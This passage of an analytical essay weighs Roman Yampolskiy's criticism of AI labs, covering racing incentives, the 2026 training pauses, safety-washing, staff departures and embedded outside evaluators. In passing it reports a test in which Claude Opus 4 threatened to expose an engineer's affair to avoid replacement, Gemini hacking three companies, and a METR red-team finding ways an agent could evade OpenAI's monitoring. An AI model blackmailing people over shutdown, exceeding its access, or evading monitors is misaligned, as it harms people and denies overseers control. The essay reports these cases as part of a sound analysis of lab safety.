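That concession is bigger than he seems to notice. The general models that governments want for cyberwarfare and planning come from the same kind of training runs that may one day produce superintelligence, and nobody knows exactly how capable a system can get before it becomes uncontrollable. A government could accept everything he says about superintelligence and still want its labs to build the next, more capable model. His reply works as an argument against racing all the way to superintelligence, but it doesn't establish where labs should stop.

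### Why build something you can't sell?

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Yampolskiy asked Fridman whether the companies were holding back for safety, or building the most capable systems they could and "hoping they can control and monetize" them. Fridman questioned whether a company would press a button to create a system it did not control, since it could not make money from one. Yampolskiy replied that he could not speak for all of them, but that some were very ambitious and "I would guess that they might".

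Fridman is right that a greedy company with perfect knowledge would not press the button. That case matches the second row of the table, where racing never benefits a lab, but the labs don't have perfect knowledge. Hoping to stay in control is enough for a company to keep racing, and good sales don't show when that hope is no longer justified. The company can make money from each model, including ones that sometimes misbehave, until it builds one it cannot control.

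### Do the warnings serve the labs?

Some critics agree with Yampolskiy that money drives the labs, but suspect that the labs' warnings serve their business interests. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight while they needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's September essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

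In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei complained about. The company was preparing to list its shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

A warning can be both true and profitable, so a profit motive is not enough to discredit it. A better test is whether the labs give something up before anyone forces them to. Sacks proposed a similar test. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that their calls to slow down were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules written in their own favour) or an election-season stunt.

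### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI had already slowed down a little. In August it said it would hold back development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. But on 28 August it began training a much more powerful model.

On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Within nine hours, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed him. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. His reasoning supports Yampolskiy's view that shareholders make caution harder, and he is in a position to know. His decision also shows that a chief executive can put off a very lucrative listing for a safety reason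 and keep his job, although a volatile stock market may have made the decision easier.

OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company began the pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When OpenAI resumed work, it cut off live internet access during frontier training. Its representatives told reporters that they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

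Anthropic took longer to slow its own training. It listed its shares about ten weeks after Amodei's call, and on 30 November he announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would give up about half of a three-month lead.

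Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, who cited a Reuters report. That counts against the idea that a chief executive who shows any caution will lose his job. But Yampolskiy's prediction was about a chief executive who stops development, and nobody has tried that. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. This is a first attempt to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors with little human direction. Yet he wants the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Yampolskiy's account of the race predicts this quite well, because it implies that a lab will slow down on its own only as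 far as it can without losing its place, and will ask for a law to require the rest.

The labs have partly met Sacks's dare. They accepted real delays before any law required them, which is hard to explain if their warnings were only a sales pitch. But the delays lasted weeks, and the race went on. In September, researchers told NPR for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that the companies were still too focused on capability while safety fell behind.

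### What Yampolskiy wants instead

Yampolskiy wants developers to stop work on superintelligence, but not on narrow AI, until someone can show how to control it. He expects this to mean a permanent ban.

Amodei means something very different by pacing. He wrote that it means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, and does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

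The same objection applies to an open-ended halt. If researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by studying advanced AI, a halt might prevent the discovery that would allow it to be lifted. Yampolskiy can dismiss this objection because he thinks there is no such discovery to make, but it should concern anyone who thinks the problem is merely unsolved. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2023. Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers could learn a good deal from those models during a halt.

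A law could also work without the labs accepting that control is impossible. In the first version of the game, a lab gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so a penalty of more than one point would make stopping the better choice, even for a lab that was sure of keeping control. The companies would struggle to arrange this on their own. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, was more optimistic and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US labs more viable.

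Whoever imposed a halt would need a way to tell whether a lab was secretly training a more powerful model. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, since he designed the scheme to check promises to slow down. But they could not check a lab in a country that refused to let them in, and if China did not join, a US halt would leave Chinese labs free to continue.

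## Do safety teams make the labs safer, or only look safer?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all employ safety researchers, and some critics say this work mainly helps the companies look responsible. They call it safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, because a lab gains trust that the work does not justify. Yampolskiy often criticizes the labs' safety work harshly, but mostly for other reasons.

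### What Yampolskiy has said about safety teams

In the June 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested that engineers at the labs must constantly be asking how to make their systems safe. Yampolskiy said he could only judge from outside, but "everyone who was working in charge of safety" had said, "You know what? I'm going home." He also suspected that the companies restricted what their staff could say.

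Yampolskiy told Fridman that safety work is very hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. His example was explainability, which means understanding what goes on inside a model. He argued that if researchers could turn a model's weights into readable code, the model could use that code to redesign itself much faster than through ordinary training. He therefore doubted that any research is purely safety work. But he said that any safety work "seems like a good idea because we are not slowing down".

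Those two remarks are hard to reconcile. If safety research adds more danger than it removes, doing more of it is a mistake no matter how fast everyone else is going. He may have meant the first as a worry and the second as a practical judgement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good historical example of the worry. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published an early version of the method. By 2022, OpenAI had found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made models better behaved and also helped make ChatGPT a hit.

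Yampolskiy is harsher about the problems the labs choose to work on. According to Speak's transcript, he told Rogan that the labs worry most about a model using a racial slur and probably spend most of their resources on preventing that, but he gave no figures. In Digital Disruption's undated interview *Roman Yampolskiy*, he joked that labs that could not make human-level AI safe had set up superintelligence safety teams to "tackle a harder problem".

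In April 2026 Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that safety research had "stopped at the level of filters and bans", which act on a model's output but don't change the model (The Singju Post has the transcript). He then corrected himself, saying that the research continued but progress had stopped. "Filters and bans" is still a poor description of what labs do, because they also train models to refuse harmful requests, which changes the models' weights.

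His argument would be stronger if he said that the change is shallow. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training the model further on 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The problem persists. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, notes that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that "bad actors" had repeatedly got past its safeguards, including for cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

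Yampolskiy also used the phrase "security theater" with Fridman, but he was talking about laws against training very large models. He thought such laws would become unenforceable once computing power was cheap enough. He supports them anyway, because red tape makes companies spend money on lawyers instead of computing.

Yampolskiy has no well-known statement that safety teams lend the labs false legitimacy, and none of this amounts to one. The closest he came on Triggernometry was to say that anyone who promises to solve the problem with a million dollars and more time is lying. Other writers have made the argument about legitimacy, and his remark about people going home is some of the best support for it.

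### The rise and fall of Superalignment

When Yampolskiy spoke to Fridman, OpenAI had just lost both leaders of its Superalignment team. The company had launched the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment work. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, mostly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. In an interview soon after the launch, Leike said he had no answer for aligning a system vastly smarter than people, and that aligning the next model was a substantially easier problem.

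The team did some real research. In one experiment, it trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to simulate people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model and came close to GPT-3.5. The result was encouraging, but the problems were easy, and the team did not present it as a solution.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the share would fall to 10% after one year and to 1.25% after four. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received even the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

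By then the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had left. Sutskever had been on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and had voted for the dismissal but changed his mind within days. He announced his departure on 14 May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike resigned within hours and was much more critical, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

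If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI got public credit for a specific pledge and did not keep it, which makes this the clearest case of safety-washing in the labs' history. But the researchers were evidently serious about their work, and one of the team's own leaders exposed the problem.

### Who left, and what they said

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories asked the companies to support open criticism and not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also asked the companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes fail.

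The signatories had reason to ask, because until that May OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign his exit agreement, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the clause after Vox reported on it. So Yampolskiy was right about the restrictions on what staff could say, at least at OpenAI.

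The table lists some of the best-known departures.

| Left | Who | Reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Set up a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI chief scientist | Wanted to pursue a personally meaningful project | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
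| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI alignment lead | Safety came second to products | Joined Anthropic to work on alignment |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | Wanted to focus on alignment and technical work | Joined Anthropic, then another start-up |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI adviser on readiness for advanced AI | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish | Independent policy research |
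| November 2024 | Steven Adler, OpenAI safety researcher | Said in January 2025 that the pace of AI terrified him | Independent writing on AI risk |
| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone, head of an OpenAI safety research team | Gave none publicly | Joined Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research | Found it hard to let values govern actions | Planned to study poetry |
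| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | Objected to its advertising plans | Wrote about it in The New York Times |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Thought the labs were gambling with people's lives | Testified to New York City Council |

Most of these ten people stayed in the field. Four took jobs at other AI companies, mainly to work on safety, and others kept working on AI risk independently. Yampolskiy's "everyone" was also an exaggeration in June 2024, because the people running safety work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still in their jobs.

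Their reasons also vary considerably. Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. Sharma's reasons come closer to the critics' case. Roko's Basilisk presents his letter as a complaint that Anthropic struggled to live up to its stated values. He did say that people there constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most, but he said he had seen the same thing in himself and in wider society.

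Coxon's resignation got the most attention, partly because Hubinger admitted in reply that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. But Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on a safety team. He complained that the companies were going ahead despite the danger, and did not call their safety work fake.

Former lab insiders testified to New York City Council on 5 October. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that a former OpenAI researcher warned there that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". This warning is very close to Yampolskiy's "lipstick on a pig". Gioino also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was.

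### What do the departures prove?

Some departures would have happened anyway. With 15% annual turnover, a lab with 100 safety researchers would lose 15 a year without any scandal, and AI researchers have had unusually good offers elsewhere. But ordinary turnover does not explain the departure of Superalignment's two leaders. If each had a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of both leaving that year by coincidence would be about 2%, and the chance of both leaving on the same day would be far smaller.

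OpenAI has also broken up several safety teams. It disbanded Brundage's group when he left in October 2024, and it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team by February 2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum, which cites a report by Platformer. One defence is that safety researchers get more done inside the teams that build the models than in a separate group that acts as if the rest of the company answers to it. This is plausible, but once the researchers are scattered, no senior person has the job of arguing for their computing power, and outsiders find it harder to tell whether the work is still going on.

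The public also hears mainly from people who leave and explain why. A researcher who is content at Anthropic has little reason to write an open letter saying so, though some people leave because they are optimistic, as Garriga-Alonso did. But there is also an opposite bias, because exit agreements, shares and the hope of working in the industry again discourage people from speaking out, and nobody knows which effect is bigger.

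The departures are good evidence about particular disputes, especially when someone like Leike names the problem and later reporting supports the account. They are weak evidence that safety teams achieve nothing, because someone who resigns over a company giving the team too little computing power presumably thought the team could have done something useful with more.

### The case that safety work does harm

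The argument about false legitimacy can apply even if everyone involved is sincere. *Beware safety-washing* describes several possible harms. People misled about what a harmful company does may work for it or give it money. They may also feel safer than they should and do too little about the danger. The essay compares this to climate campaigners encouraging people to reuse towels when far more effective actions are available.

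*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that the labs use alignment work to appear safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules. It adds that encouraging talented people to apply for safety jobs supplies OpenAI and Anthropic with engineers who help them scale up their technology.

A commenter on another essay, *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, compared AI with virology. People who worry about pandemics do not usually start synthetic virology companies to contain viruses better than their competitors. The commenter thought some in the AI safety community defend the labs because they benefit financially.

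A safety team does harm overall if the reassurance it provides adds more risk than its work removes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a safety team's work would cut it to 18%, and a strict law would halve whatever risk remained. Without the team, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so the average risk is 15%. With the team, the average risk is lower unless its reassurance cuts the law's chances to a third or less. If the team only reduced the risk to 19%, it would do harm once the law's chances fell below about 42%.

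These numbers are invented, but they show what the critics need to establish. Modest reassurance is enough to outweigh the benefit of a safety team that achieves very little, but not of one that makes a real difference. Yampolskiy expects safety research to fail in the end, so he has more reason than most to worry about the reassurance. It is a little surprising that he still favours the research.

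The critics' claim about avoiding rules is easier to check. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, compares lab leaders' statements with their companies' conduct. It accuses Amodei of calling for testing and auditing while lobbying against both in California. In July 2024, Anthropic did ask legislators to weaken a California safety bill so that the state could generally act only after a disaster or when one was imminent. After they amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill that became law. This record fits the critics' account fairly well, but Anthropic did not refuse all regulation.

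The claim that Anthropic employs safety researchers to reassure people looks weaker now that two of them, Hubinger and Marks, have publicly admitted that alignment is unsolved. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that researchers outside the labs are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. This is a good reply to people who think the whole subject is marketing, but a weaker one to the safety-washing argument, because a sincere researcher can still make an employer look better than it deserves.

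### What the labs can show for their safety work

Some of Yampolskiy's best evidence against the labs comes from their own safety staff, because labs sometimes publish findings that make their products look bad. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. When Triggernometry's hosts brought up an experiment of this kind, Yampolskiy used it to argue that AI already has a self-preservation instinct.

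The companies also admitted to several real failures in 2026. Millar lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between July and September, and takes them as proof that the labs have failed at safety. The disclosures count against the labs' safeguards, but they also show that outsiders can learn about failures. This can take months: Google announced only on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies' systems in May.

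Labs have held some models back as well. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and started the AI boom anyway. In April 2026 Yampolskiy himself mentioned that Anthropic had held back a model that was very good at hacking and was trying to get it to cyber defenders first. OpenAI lost some training time to two pauses later that year. A safety effort that existed only for show would avoid delays like these, although holding back a model because it is too powerful is also good publicity.

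The safety effort is small compared with the work on capability. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called investment in such jobs a rounding error beside spending on capability. Her estimate was rough, and counting job titles misses engineers who do safety work as part of another job. But the gap she describes is so wide that a better count probably wouldn't close it.

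Outsiders also see only the findings that a lab allows its staff to publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they turned their research into products. Communications staff could block a paper because it might alarm the public or help a competitor. An embarrassing publication therefore shows that some bad news gets out, but outsiders can't tell from it how much is withheld.

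### Letting outsiders in

One way around this problem is to let outsiders see what the company's staff see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have narrower publishing rights.

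OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what they write and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier test at OpenAI suggests that such access can make a practical difference. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could have evaded that system. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

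The evaluators found a serious gap that OpenAI's own staff had left open, OpenAI closed it, and the public could read about it. This is better evidence that safety work can make a lab safer than anything a company says about its own culture. But the evaluators have less power than Anthropic suggests when it compares them to resident bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish a report and hope the lab acts on it.
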